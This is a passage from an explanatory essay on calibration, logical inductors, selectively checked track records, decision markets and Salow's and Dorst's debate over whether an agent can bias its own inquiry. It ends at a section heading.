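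The calibration proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor kept forecasting about a 30% chance of rain, and it rained on 40% of those days. A rival hypothesis that made the same forecasts, but slightly raised those near 30%, would fit the data better, and its advantage would grow without limit. But the rival is one of the hypotheses that the predictor combines, so its advantage cannot exceed a fixed bound. The persistent error is therefore impossible, provided the predictor sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

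Kusum also considered data in which questions and answers alternate. If a computable rule fixes the answers, the probability that Kusum's predictor gives to the correct answer approaches 1, even when someone chooses the questions adversarially.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks this protection. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, whose work Kusum builds on, constructed a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it. They chose the other bits based on the predictor's forecasts, and the predictor never became reliably confident about the copied bits. A normalized version of the same predictor does learn the pattern. So an unlucky or hostile choice of questions can stop one learner from finding a simple rule that a closely related learner finds.

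### Late answers and the clusters sequence

A logical inductor often has to price many statements before it learns whether the earlier ones were true. The calibration theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, *recurring calibration*, is therefore weaker than Dawid's. If the share of true statements at a given price never converges, the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning to that price.

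Their example is a sequence called "clusters". It uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) is far too large to write out. The first statement is that digit number Ack(1, 1) of pi is even. The next 10 are all the same claim about digit number Ack(2, 2), the next 100 about digit number Ack(3, 3), and so on, with each cluster ten times as large as the one before. The statements in a cluster are either all true or all false.

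A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give each statement 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices do approach 50% if the digits really are hard to predict. Suppose the clusters happen to alternate between true and false:

| Clusters so far | Statements | True | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 111 | 101 | 91% |
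| 4 | 1,111 | 101 | 9% |
| 5 | 11,111 | 10,101 | 91% |

Each new cluster outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the share swings back and forth forever and spends little time near 50%. The record therefore looks badly calibrated almost all the time, even though the credences are as good as they could be.

A trader cannot profit from the swings either. If it bought one share of every statement at 50 cents, it would be down $454.50 after four clusters and up $4,545.50 after five. Its losses would grow without limit along with its gains, so it would not exploit the market.

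*Recurring unbiasedness* extends the guarantee to selected statements. Give the ith statement φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, where an efficient program computes the weights from the prices so far, the weights vary continuously with those prices, and they add up to infinity. Let Yᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The average error of the prices is then

Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

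For a logical inductor, this average keeps coming arbitrarily close to 0, so if it converges, it converges to 0. The weights correspond to Dawid's test set, except that they can include a statement partially.

They also rule out a trick that calibration alone permits. Suppose only 70 of the 100 statements that an agent calls 80% likely are true. If the agent can pick its questions, it can add 50 true statements it is sure of and label them 80% as well. Now 120 of the 150 statements are true, which is 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this kind of cheating as the reason for wanting a stronger property than calibration. If an efficient program can tell the easy statements from the hard ones, a weighting can select the easy ones and show that 80% is too low for them.

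For a logical inductor, the information "already reflected in the credence" is roughly whatever a polynomial-time strategy can detect. The guarantee does not cover a query policy with more computing power. If someone has a table of distant digits of pi and asks only about digits that are 7, the inductor will give "this digit is a 7" a credence of about 10% each time, even though every statement is true.

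A logical inductor's average error also converges to 0 if the weights select statements spaced so far apart that an efficient program can work out each answer before the next selected statement comes up. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *unbiasedness from feedback*. Choosing which statements to count can therefore correct an agent's record as well as distort it. For example, an agent working through the clusters sequence could grade one statement, wait for its answer and only then grade another. Its record would settle at about 50%, although the waits would be absurdly long.

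### Bets that never pay out

So far the answers have always arrived eventually. An agent that controls the checking can prevent this.

If the agent in the bridge example decides which simulations to run, the deductive process lists only the results of those runs. The bridge would fail under load case 12, and running that simulation would prove it, but the agent never runs it and nothing on the list bears on the result. The market prices "the bridge fails under load case 12" at 20 cents every day.

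A trader buys one share a day. After n days, its net worth depends on the world:

| World | Net worth after n days | After 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge fails | +$0.80 × n | +$800 |
| The bridge holds | −$0.20 × n | −$200 |

Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, because nothing on the list excludes either. The trader's possible losses therefore grow without limit, so by definition it does not exploit the market, even though every share it bought was underpriced. If the agent had run the simulation, the result would have ruled out the worlds in which the bridge holds, and the trader would have exploited the market just as the buyer of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents did.

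An unsettled price can be wrong, but it cannot approach 0 or 1, because a trader could then exploit it. If the price kept falling towards 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but would end up with an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. If the price kept rising towards 1, a trader could exploit it in the same way by betting against it.

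Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *non-dogmatism*. It implies that if an agent avoids an answer and the deductive process never settles the statement, a logical inductor's price for that statement must stay below 1 in the limit, even if the statement is provable. Some lasting error about such a statement is therefore unavoidable.

Two other guarantees survive when the agent leaves questions out:

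- **Convergence.** The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, never holding more than one share. Its profit would be in cash, so it would not need the sentence to be settled.
- **Coherence with what has been settled.** The limiting prices obey the laws of probability over all worlds consistent with the list. If the list shows that two statements cannot both be true, for example, their limiting prices add up to the price of "one or the other".

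The stronger guarantees require a deductive process that is complete for the theory, meaning that it eventually rules out every world that the theory rules out. Completeness is needed to guarantee that the price of every theorem approaches 1, that the agent learns patterns of theorems before anyone proves them, and that it is calibrated on all the statements that the theory decides. With an incomplete process, the calibration theorems still hold for sequences of statements that the process settles.

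A complete process doesn't have to list each theorem separately. If "A or B" and "not B" are on the list, A follows by elementary logic. An agent that wanted to avoid learning A would also have to keep such combinations off the list.

The construction also works if the agent bases its checks on earlier prices. As long as a program makes each day's selection from the prices of previous days, the selections and prices can be computed in turn, and together they still form a deductive process and a logical inductor for it. So the agent can pass the test while using its own credences to decide which of them get tested.

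### A perfect record on half the claims

Suppose an agent assigns 80% probability to each of 100 claims, but only 50 are true. If it checks 50 of the claims and 40 of those turn out true, an ordinary track record will show an 80% success rate, which matches its forecasts.

| Claims | Number | True | Share true | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checked | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Unchecked | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.52 |
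| All | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.34 |

On the checked claims, the agent is perfectly calibrated and has a respectable Brier score. Over all 100 claims, its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

This can happen without the agent intending it. The agent may check the claims that are easiest to check, and those may be true more often than the rest. A search for proofs will favor true claims if they tend to have short proofs and false ones have only long refutations. Checking 1,000 claims in the same way would give the same 80%, so more data of this kind wouldn't show that the unchecked half is different.

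### Markets that settle only the chosen option

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in *decision markets*, where forecasters predict what would happen under each of several options and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose one. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes Chen and Kash's model of this. The decision-maker takes only one option, so nobody finds out what the others would have led to. In that setting, an ordinary proper score such as the Brier score no longer makes honest forecasting the best strategy.

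The obvious rule is to choose the option with the highest forecast, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls the MAX rule. Othman and Sandholm analysed its incentives in 2010. To see what goes wrong, suppose an expert believes that option A has a 60% chance of success and option B a 10% chance. The expert's penalty is the Brier score of the forecast for whichever option is chosen.

If the expert reports honestly, the decision-maker takes A, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert says 5% for A and 10% for B, the decision-maker takes B, and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The expert gains by lying about A, and the lie is never checked because nobody tries A. The forecast for B does get checked, and it is honest and calibrated, but the decision-maker has given up a 60% chance of success for a 10% chance.

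The standard remedy is to choose at random, with some positive chance for every option, and to divide the penalty by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the option with the higher forecast has a 90% chance and the other has 10%. If the expert reports honestly, the expected penalty is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33

The chances cancel out, so each forecast counts as much as if it were certain to be checked. The false report of 5% for A now raises the expected penalty from 0.33 to about 0.63. *Securities Based Decision Markets* explains that a forecaster has the same expected payoff as in a set of separate, ordinary prediction markets. Forecasters don't need to know the chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

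*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves the result when every action has a positive chance of being taken regardless of the forecast, and the forecast does not change what each action would lead to. It also gives a case in which the method fails because some action has no chance of being taken.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that keeping forecasts honest in this way requires the decision-maker to sometimes take an option with a worse forecast. In the example, the decision-maker would take B one time in ten. The paper proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy that people can observe whichever option is chosen. The decision-maker can then always take the best-looking option, though this depends on finding a good proxy. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead studied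 experts who recommend a single option. Their solution is, in effect, to pay the expert a share of whatever the chosen option earns.

### A known chance of being checked

The remedy is to give every claim a positive chance of being checked and to weight each checked claim by one divided by that chance, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*. It suits track records better than it suits decision markets, because checking an agent's claims is usually less burdensome than carrying out a bad decision.

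It allows the agent to keep its preferences. Suppose the agent has the same 100 claims and still prefers the 50 it checked before. Each of those now has a 90% chance of being checked, and each of the others has a 10% chance, so the agent still checks 50 claims on average.

| Group | Checked | True among checked | Weight | Weighted claims | Weighted true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred | 45 | 36 | 1/0.9 | 50 | 40 |
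| Other | 5 | 1 | 1/0.1 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 37 | – | 100 | 50 |

The raw record is 74% true (37 of 50), which looks close to the stated 80%, but weighting the record gives the real figure of 50%.

These are averages over many draws. A single draw is noisy because each of the roughly five checks in the second group stands for ten claims. If the draws are independent, the weighted estimate of the share of true claims has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The error would be about 7 points if every claim had a 50% chance of being checked, and more than 30 points if the chance for the second group fell to 1%. The weighted estimate is correct on average at any positive chance, but a very small chance makes it nearly useless for a short record.

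The agent also must not control the draw. It must state its credence first, and the draw must not depend on the answer except through the known chances. If the agent can quietly abandon a check that is going badly, the weights no longer use the real chance that a check is finished, and the old bias returns. The same problem arises when people on forecasting platforms choose which questions to answer, because nobody knows the chance that a given question would have attracted a forecast.

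Weighting can correct the record only for claims that a check would resolve. If a draw selects a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, no search will settle it.

Giving every sentence a chance of being checked also restores the guarantees of a logical inductor that depend on a complete deductive process. If each sentence has a fixed positive chance of being drawn each day, and the agent searches longer for a proof or refutation with each draw, then with probability one it eventually settles every provable sentence. A fixed schedule that works through all possible proofs in turn achieves the same without randomness, and the agent can still spend most of its time on the questions it prefers.

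## Can an agent steer its own conclusions by choosing what to investigate?

An agent that decides which answers get checked can distort its track record. But if it knows how it is choosing what to investigate and can tell what it has learned, it cannot on average raise its credence in a claim it would like to believe, even by choosing an investigation that will probably support the claim. It can still influence how far its credence is likely to move and where the credence stops. Philosophers disagree about whether cases involving evidence that is hard to interpret are an exception.

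### Why the average stays put

Suppose an agent has credence P(H) in a hypothesis H and is about to investigate. Exactly one of the outcomes E₁, …, Eₙ will occur, and after seeing outcome Eᵢ the agent will have credence P(H | Eᵢ). To find the credence it expects to end up with, multiply each possible new credence by the chance of that outcome and add up the results:

Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(H | Eᵢ) = Σ P(H and Eᵢ) = P(H)

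The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because the outcomes cover every way H could be true. The result is called *conservation of expected evidence*.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a bridge has a hidden crack. A scan sounds an alarm 80% of the time if there is a crack and 20% of the time if there isn't. The probability of an alarm is therefore 38%, and an alarm would raise the engineer's credence to 63.2%. The probability of no alarm is 62%, and that result would lower the credence to 9.7%. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 30%. A different scan could lead to different credences, but their weighted average would still be 30%. The same is true of a plan in which each result determines the next scan, because the expected credence after each scan equals the credence before it.

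The engineer calculates the average from what they know at the start. Someone who already knows there is a crack would expect the engineer's credence to rise, to about 52% on average.

### Reading only the believers' books

In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow considers a person who wants to believe that their colleagues like them, whether or not it is true, and asks if this person could set up an inquiry that favours the pleasant answer.

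Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if, before it starts, the claim's expected final support is greater than its current support. The most blatant case is a "sure-win" investigation, which is guaranteed to produce evidence for the claim. A "no-lose" investigation, a term Salow takes from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, might produce evidence for the claim and cannot produce evidence against it. An investigation that is certain to settle the claim is unbiased. If the initial support is x, it rises by 1 − x with probability x and falls by x with probability 1 − x, so the expected change is zero.

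The definition concerns evidence, not belief. Someone could print the case for a claim in a handsome font and the case against it in Comic Sans, and might well be swayed by the result, but the evidence would be the same in any font. Salow also sets aside two other kinds of case:

- **Forgetting.** A person could ask a friend to tell them in a year's time that they are popular, and then forget having asked.
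- **Actions that are themselves evidence.** Someone who takes up smoking gains evidence that they will develop lung cancer, but there is nothing odd about how they investigated the question.

In the remaining kind of bias, the agent knows throughout that it is steering its own conclusions. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this was possible. He suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

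Salow replies with the example of a reader choosing between a creationist book and a biology textbook. A reader who picks the creationist book expects it to contain facts that are hard for the theory of evolution to explain, and a rational reader's credence in evolution already allows for such facts. The book will lower that credence only if its case is stronger than expected, and should raise it if the case is weaker than expected.

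Suppose the reader is 90% confident that evolution is true, and thinks the book has a 60% chance of making a strong case if evolution is false and a 20% chance if it is true. Overall, the book then has a 24% chance of making a strong case, which would lower the reader's confidence to 75%, and a 76% chance of making a weak one, which would raise it to about 95%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 90%.

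A juror is in the same position after hearing the prosecution. The facts may look damning, but the juror knew that the prosecutor would present only damning facts. More elaborate schemes fail too. If a loyal friend promises to speak up only when you are popular, you can infer from their silence that you are unpopular.

Salow accepts that selective reading often works in practice, because people tend to neglect how their evidence was selected. In that case they are exploiting their own mistakes. (A reader who was never told about the selection is also vulnerable, through no fault of their own.)

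### Knowing what one has learned

Conservation of expected evidence assumes the agent can tell which outcome occurred. Salow states this as the *access principle*: if something is part of your evidence, your evidence entails that it is, and if it isn't, your evidence entails that it isn't.

The second half is controversial. Many philosophers hold that someone who looks at a red wall in good light learns that the wall is red. On this view, if the wall is white but lit by a red lamp, the viewer learns only that it looks red, and cannot tell that anything is missing. Salow shows how to exploit this. You ask a friend who knows whether you are popular to paint a white wall red if you are, or to shine a red light on it if you aren't, and then you look at the wall.

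If you started at 50% and are popular, you learn the wall is red, and your credence should rise to 100%. If you are unpopular, you learn nothing and stay at 50%. Your expected credence is 75%, so this would be a no-lose investigation.

A second trick uses a clock with one hand and no markings, which you can read only to within one minute. Your friend sets the hand to 53 if you are popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If it is at 53, you can rule out nothing, so your credence that you are popular stays at 50%. If it is at 52, you can rule out 54, one of the two settings used if you are unpopular, and your credence rises to 67%. The same happens at 54. Your expected credence is 58%, and you gain confidence only when you are unpopular.

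If you used both tricks, you would be certain to get evidence that you are popular. Salow finds this absurd and concludes that the descriptions of the wall and the clock must be wrong. He thinks that in either lighting you learn only that the wall looks red.

He also proves that if the access principle holds, no open-eyed inquiry is biased, and that if it fails anywhere, someone could in theory use the failure to build a trick with the same structure as the wall or the clock.

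Salow acknowledges that the access principle is radical. He thinks the best objection to it is that rational people can be wrong about almost anything, while only truths can be evidence. Someone could then rationally believe a falsehood, take it to be part of their evidence, and be unable to tell that it isn't. Anyone who finds this objection more convincing than the claim that the wall trick is absurd may reject the access principle and conclude that biased inquiry is possible.

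The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each piece of evidence supports, never thinks of new possibilities and sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. No bounded reasoner meets the last condition. Salow leaves open whether someone could bias an inquiry that consists only of thinking, as it does for a reasoner choosing among proofs.

### Choosing the spread

Conservation fixes only the average. The agent can still choose how widely its possible future credences are spread around it.

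An agent with a 30% credence in H can keep it at 30% by avoiding every question that bears on H, or it can settle H and move its credence to 0% or 100%. The variance of its future credence measures how much it expects to learn, because its expected Brier score (lower is better) falls by exactly that amount. The engineer's expected score is 0.21 before the scan and 0.14 after it. Settling H would bring the score to 0, and avoiding the question would leave it at 0.21.

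The agent can also choose the shape of the distribution of its possible later credences. A programmer who is 80% sure that a program has no bug could run a test that would catch half of all bugs. The test has a 10% chance of finding a bug, which would lower the credence to 0%, and a 90% chance of finding nothing, which would raise it to about 89%. The programmer can be 90% confident that the test will raise the credence, even though the expected credence is still 80%.

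### Choosing when to stop

An agent that wants to be at least 90% confident of something can keep investigating until its credence reaches 90% and then stop. Salow notes that this strategy raises the agent's chance of reaching that confidence, even though the inquiry may be unbiased by his definition.

The chance has a limit, however. Suppose the agent starts at 0.3 and stops when its credence reaches 0.9, or after N questions if that never happens. Let r be the chance that it reaches 0.9. By conservation, its expected credence when it stops is 0.3. The successful runs contribute at least 0.9 × r to that average, and the others contribute at least 0, since no credence is negative. Therefore

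0.9 × r ≤ 0.3, so r ≤ 1/3

The limit holds however large N is, so it also applies to an agent that never runs out of questions. In general, the chance that the agent's credence ever rises from p to c is at most p/c.

A similar calculation limits the chance that the agent is led to believe a falsehood. By the agent's own probabilities, at most 10% of the claims that reach 0.9 are false. Since H has at most a 1/3 chance of reaching 0.9, the chance that it reaches 0.9 and is false is at most 1/30. Dividing by the 70% chance that H is false shows that, if H is false, it has at most a 4.8% chance of reaching 0.9.

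| Target, starting from 30% | Highest chance of reaching it | Chance if the question is simply settled | Highest chance if H is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 43% |
| 90% | 33% | 30% | 4.8% |

Stopping early barely raises the chance of reaching a high target, but it can double the chance of reaching a target of 50%. An agent could reach the 60% limit with a test that H always passes if it is true and fails four times in seven if it is false. Among 100 such hypotheses, the 30 true ones pass, as do 30 of the 70 false ones. The agent is left with 60 hypotheses at a credence of 50%, and half of them are true, so it is perfectly calibrated.

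This matters if 50% is the threshold for action. An agent that stops there acts in 60 cases out of 100, whereas it would act in only 30 if it settled every question. But it gains nothing by its own standards. Suppose an action earns $1 if H is true and loses $1 if H is false, so 50% is the break-even point. Settling all 100 questions would earn $30. Stopping at 50% earns $30 and loses $30, which is no better than never investigating or acting. The strategy only makes sense for an agent that has some other reason to act.

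Some stopping rules that look rigged are not. In one of Salow's examples, a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and someone tosses it until heads outnumber tails. This is bound to happen eventually, yet the result may be evidence that the coin is fair. If the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, stopping after k tails and k + 1 heads is 1.2 × 0.96ᵏ times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one. Stopping after a single head is therefore slight evidence of bias, but stopping after five or more tails is evidence of fairness. After 50 heads and 49 tails, someone who started with a 50% probability that the coin was biased should lower it to 14%.

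Conventional significance tests lack this protection. If a researcher runs a standard test after every observation and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, they will eventually get such a result with probability one, even if there is no effect.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

*Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, gives conditions under which a Bayesian cannot design an experiment that is certain to raise their credence in a chosen hypothesis. It also shows that such an experiment can be possible if credences are not *countably additive*. Credences are countably additive if the probability that one of infinitely many incompatible possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. De Finetti and Savage required this only for finite numbers of possibilities.

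Without countable additivity, an agent can be sure in advance that an investigation will raise its credence in a hypothesis. Suppose an agent has 30% credence in H, and someone is about to announce a whole number. If H is true, the announcer gets the number by tossing a coin until it lands heads and counting the tosses, so 1 has a probability of 1/2, 2 has a probability of 1/4, and so on. If H is false, the announcer chooses from all the whole numbers with equal probability, which must be 0 for each. Any number announced therefore raises the agent's credence in H to 100%. Countable additivity rules out the equal-probability choice, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and infinitely many zeros add up to 0.

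If the agent believes this story, every number it could hear has a positive probability under H and a probability of 0 under not-H. The agent therefore knows before it listens that any number will raise its credence in H from 30% to 100%. The proof of conservation fails because it requires the probabilities of the separate outcomes to add up to 1, and here they add up to 0.3.

*Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) treats an example of reasoning to a foregone conclusion as a paradox of finite additivity. The paradox is not much of a problem for a bounded agent whose whole investigation has finitely many possible outcomes, because its credences then only need to add up over those outcomes.

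### Evidence that is hard to read

The philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts the mathematics but rejects Salow's conclusion. He argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that a rational person can expect their opinion to move in a particular direction if the evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that it is rational to be unsure what the rational response to it is.

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley will see a string of letters with some blanks, such as P_A_ET, and have seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits. A fair coin toss has determined whether the puzzle is solvable (heads) or unsolvable (tails), so her credence that it has a solution starts at 50%.

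If she finds "planet", she knows she should be certain that there is a word. If she finds nothing, she doesn't know how doubtful to be, because there may be no word or she may be missing an obvious one. Dorst suggests that a solvable string may look subtly "word-like", and that a rational person responds to this even though she can't be sure whether she has noticed it.

In his model, Haley finds half of the words that exist. The table compares the standard Bayesian response with Dorst's.

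| Case | Chance | Standard credence in a word | Dorst's credence in a word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average credence | | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Expected Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The standard reasoner learns only whether the search succeeded and expects to end up with a credence of 50%. Haley expects to end up at 58%, because solvable puzzles raise her credence by more than unsolvable ones lower it. Her credence is still at least as accurate as the standard reasoner's in every case, and more accurate when she misses a word.

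Dorst judges whether a change of opinion is rational by asking whether the earlier self would let the later self make its decisions. The earlier self *values* the update if it would do this for every possible decision. When the conditions are spelled out in a natural way, this is equivalent to two other requirements. One is that the earlier self expects the update to improve its accuracy on every reasonable measure, and the other is that no bookie can make a Dutch book against the update.

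Two theorems connect this standard to conservation of expected evidence. If evidence is never ambiguous, the earlier self values an update exactly when conservation holds. But if an update is ambiguous and some earlier self values it, conservation can fail. The simplest example has a good case and a bad case, each with probability 50%. In the good case you become certain that you are in it, and in the bad case your credence in the good case stays at 50%. You never lose accuracy, yet your expected credence in the good case rises from 50% to 75%.

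This has the same structure as the red wall trick. Salow thinks the expected rise shows that such evidence is impossible, and Dorst thinks it shows that rational opinions can drift.

The drift in one valued update is still limited. Dorst notes that if the earlier self values the later one and expects with probability s that its credence will end at t or above, its present credence must be at least s × t, which is the p/c limit again. Even with ambiguous evidence, an agent that starts at 30% has at most a one-in-three chance of ending at 90%, as long as its earlier self values the whole change.

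### From a small drift to near certainty

To get past this limit, Dorst weakens the standard, requiring only that each update be valued with respect to the questions the person should care about. Haley might care how the coins landed and whether she found each word, but not which letters she saw.

She now does a long series of puzzles, each with its own coin. After each one she forgets the letters but keeps her credence, and with no hints left to interpret, she stops wondering whether she interpreted them correctly. Dorst proves that every step is valued in this weaker sense, so she expects each step to make her opinions about the coins at least as accurate, and no bookie can make a Dutch book against it with bets about the coins. Yet if the series is long enough, she can predict with arbitrarily high confidence that she will end up almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads.

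With 100 coins, she starts out 46% confident that more than half will land heads. In a typical series, 50 do. She finds 25 of the words. Her credence in heads is 2/3 for each of the 25 she missed and 1/3 for each of the 50 unsolvable strings. She therefore expects about 58 heads in total and ends up about 97% confident that more than 50 coins landed heads, which is false.

At the start, Haley would not want her final self to make decisions about the total for her, though she is content with each step when it comes. The result also relies on forgetting, which Salow excluded. Dorst mentions an alternative in which Haley forgets nothing but cares only about the current puzzle, so during the process she doesn't care about the claim her opinion is drifting on.

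### Looking for flaws

Dorst applies the model to people who choose which evidence to scrutinize. Someone who doubts that guns increase safety may spend longer looking for flaws in a study that supports the claim. Finding a flaw, like finding a word, makes it clear what to conclude. A reader who finds none is unsure whether the study is sound or the flaw is well hidden. In one of Dorst's worked examples, a person with a 25% credence that guns increase safety expects it to fall to 24.2% after scrutinizing a favourable study. The shift is small, but such shifts could add up to a large one if the person always scrutinizes studies on the same side.

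An agent can follow such a policy because it wants to be accurate, not because it wants to confirm its beliefs. People have usually learned how to rebut arguments against their views, so they are better at finding flaws on the opposing side. Always examining the study in which a flaw would be easiest to find may therefore be the search that most improves their accuracy. Dorst simulated two groups that were good at finding flaws on opposite sides, and their beliefs moved apart even though every member always made the choice they expected to be most accurate.

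The code for these simulations is in a notebook, Dorst (2021), in *Rational polarization and ambiguous evidence*, which also lists some of their weaknesses. The results are strange if the chance of finding a flaw can reach 0 or 1, and Dorst could not rule out an error in the code.

The notebook also contains a model that bears on Parfit's suggestion. A reader who is 50% confident of a claim is about to hear an argument for it, and recognizes a good argument more easily than a bad one. If the argument is good, the reader's credence rises to 74%, and if it is bad, it falls only to 44%. With equal chances of each, the expected credence is 59%. On these assumptions, reading only the believers' books would work even for a rational reader who knew how the books had been chosen.

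### The word-search experiment

Dorst tested whether people's opinions drift in this way. He recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant received evidence about four coin tosses and reported their confidence before and after each piece. The experiment varied two things independently:

- **Direction.** "Headsers" could get decisive evidence only if the coin landed heads, and "Tailsers" only if it landed tails.
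- **Ambiguity.** Some participants did word puzzles. The others saw a marble drawn from an urn, where a black marble settled the question and any other colour was weak but clear evidence.

The marble task controlled for the possibility that people simply underreact to weak evidence. If everyone had followed the standard Bayesian rule, both groups would have averaged about 50% on it.

| Evidence | Headsers' average confidence in heads | Tailsers' average confidence in heads | Gap |
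| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The gap was about 15 points larger with word puzzles (95% confidence interval: 7.2 to 22.6). In the word task, the Headsers and Tailsers differed by 1.58 standard deviations when Dorst averaged each participant's answers. When he treated every answer separately, they differed by 0.70, compared with 0.24 in the marble task.

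Five of Dorst's six main preregistered predictions succeeded. The exception was the prediction that Headsers would be more confident of heads after word puzzles than after marbles. They were, but the difference (57.7% against 54.6%) was not statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence that word searches push opinions in a predictable direction, but weaker evidence that the push is rational. People who overestimate how many words they miss would drift in the same way, and the marbles don't control for that. The best test of Dorst's explanation was its prediction that people pick up on hints, so those who missed a word should be more confident that their string had a solution than those whose string had none. Among people who reported finding no word, average confidence was 42.0% with a solvable string and 39.0% with an unsolvable one, not a significant difference. Many people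 who reported finding a word were not very confident of it, so Dorst then counted only those with 100% confidence as having found one, a definition he had not registered in advance. The averages for the rest became 52.3% and 44.6%, a significant difference.

### What did Haley observe?

The main objection is that the ambiguity disappears once someone says exactly what Haley observes. The blog post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* argues that either she notices that the string looks word-like or she doesn't. If she has a credence for each combination of what she might notice and whether there is a word, she can update on what she noticed, and conservation holds. According to the post, real people can't keep track of so many combinations, so their opinions may drift, but this drift is a failure of rationality.

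Dorst anticipated this kind of objection and replies that it assumes anyone who can respond to a difference can also detect it with certainty. Haley can respond to a hint without being sure that there was one, just as people can be humble without being sure that they are. Even if she knows what her credence is, she may doubt that it is the rational one.

A comment below the post proposes a bet to show that Haley's position is costly. The bettor buys a ticket from Haley for 50 cents that pays $1 on heads. The bettor also pays now for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, to be delivered after the search, at the lower price Haley expects to put on tails by then. The tickets together cost less than $1 and one of them must pay out, so the bettor is sure to profit. But Haley has no reason to sell the tails ticket for less than 50 cents, because she currently thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin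 landed tails.

A patient bettor can do better by waiting. Suppose the bettor buys a ticket on heads at 50 cents before each search and sells it back at Haley's own price afterwards:

| Case | Chance | Selling price | Bettor's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | $1.00 | +50 cents |
| She misses the word | 1/4 | $0.67 | +17 cents |
| There is no word | 1/2 | $0.33 | −17 cents |

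The bettor can lose on any one search, so this is not a Dutch book. But the average profit is about 8 cents per search, and the bettor doesn't need to know any English. If the searches go on forever, then with probability one the total profit grows without limit while the largest cumulative loss stays finite. If Haley posted her credences as prices in a logical induction market, this trader would exploit her. Dorst's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies to bets whose terms are fixed in advance, and this bettor trades at whatever price Haley names.

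Haley could also foresee the problem and correct for it. Before she starts, she can calculate that lowering her credence by 1/9 whenever she finds no word would improve her expected Brier score from 0.083 to 0.074 and bring her expected credence back to exactly 50%. Dorst's argument assumes that she can't make this correction, and can only keep her old credences, switch to particular credences chosen in advance, or adopt the ambiguous update uncorrected. That may be true of someone with seven seconds and no record of past searches. An agent that can read its own credences and compare them with earlier results would notice that they are about 8 points too high on average, and could subtract the difference.

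## Can a reasoner mislead itself by choosing which proofs to look at?

Salow's proof that nobody can bias an open-eyed inquiry assumes an agent that sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. He left open what happens when an inquiry consists only of thinking. If one natural kind of bounded reasoner updates on theorems by the usual Bayesian rule, seeing true theorems in the wrong order can push its credence in an unsettled statement close to 0, then close to 1, and so on without end. Researchers in agent foundations have found two ways to stop these swings, but neither gives much protection in the short run.

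### Learning that x implies t

The engineer with the bridge scan could list the possible results in advance and work out how each would change her credence. A reasoner thinking about mathematics can try to do the same, but some of the results on its list are impossible, and it can't tell which.

Suppose a reasoner has a 50% credence in a statement x and thinks that, if x is true, another statement t is as likely to be true as false. The reasoner then learns that x implies t.

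| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x and t are both true | 25% | 33% |
| x is true and t is false | 25% | 0% |
| x is false | 50% | 67% |

The proof rules out one of the ways x could have been true, so the credence in x falls from 50% to 33%. Something similar can happen to people. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may come to doubt the axiom.

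Conservation of expected evidence holds by the reasoner's own probabilities. The reasoner gave "x implies t" a 75% chance of being true. Its credence in x would become 1/3 if the implication turned out true and 1 if it turned out false, so its expected credence is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1, which is 50%. But if t is a theorem, then "x implies t" is also a theorem, and the second result was never possible. Anyone who knows that t is a theorem can therefore predict that the reasoner's credence in x will fall when it sees a proof of "x implies t".

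### Halving the odds

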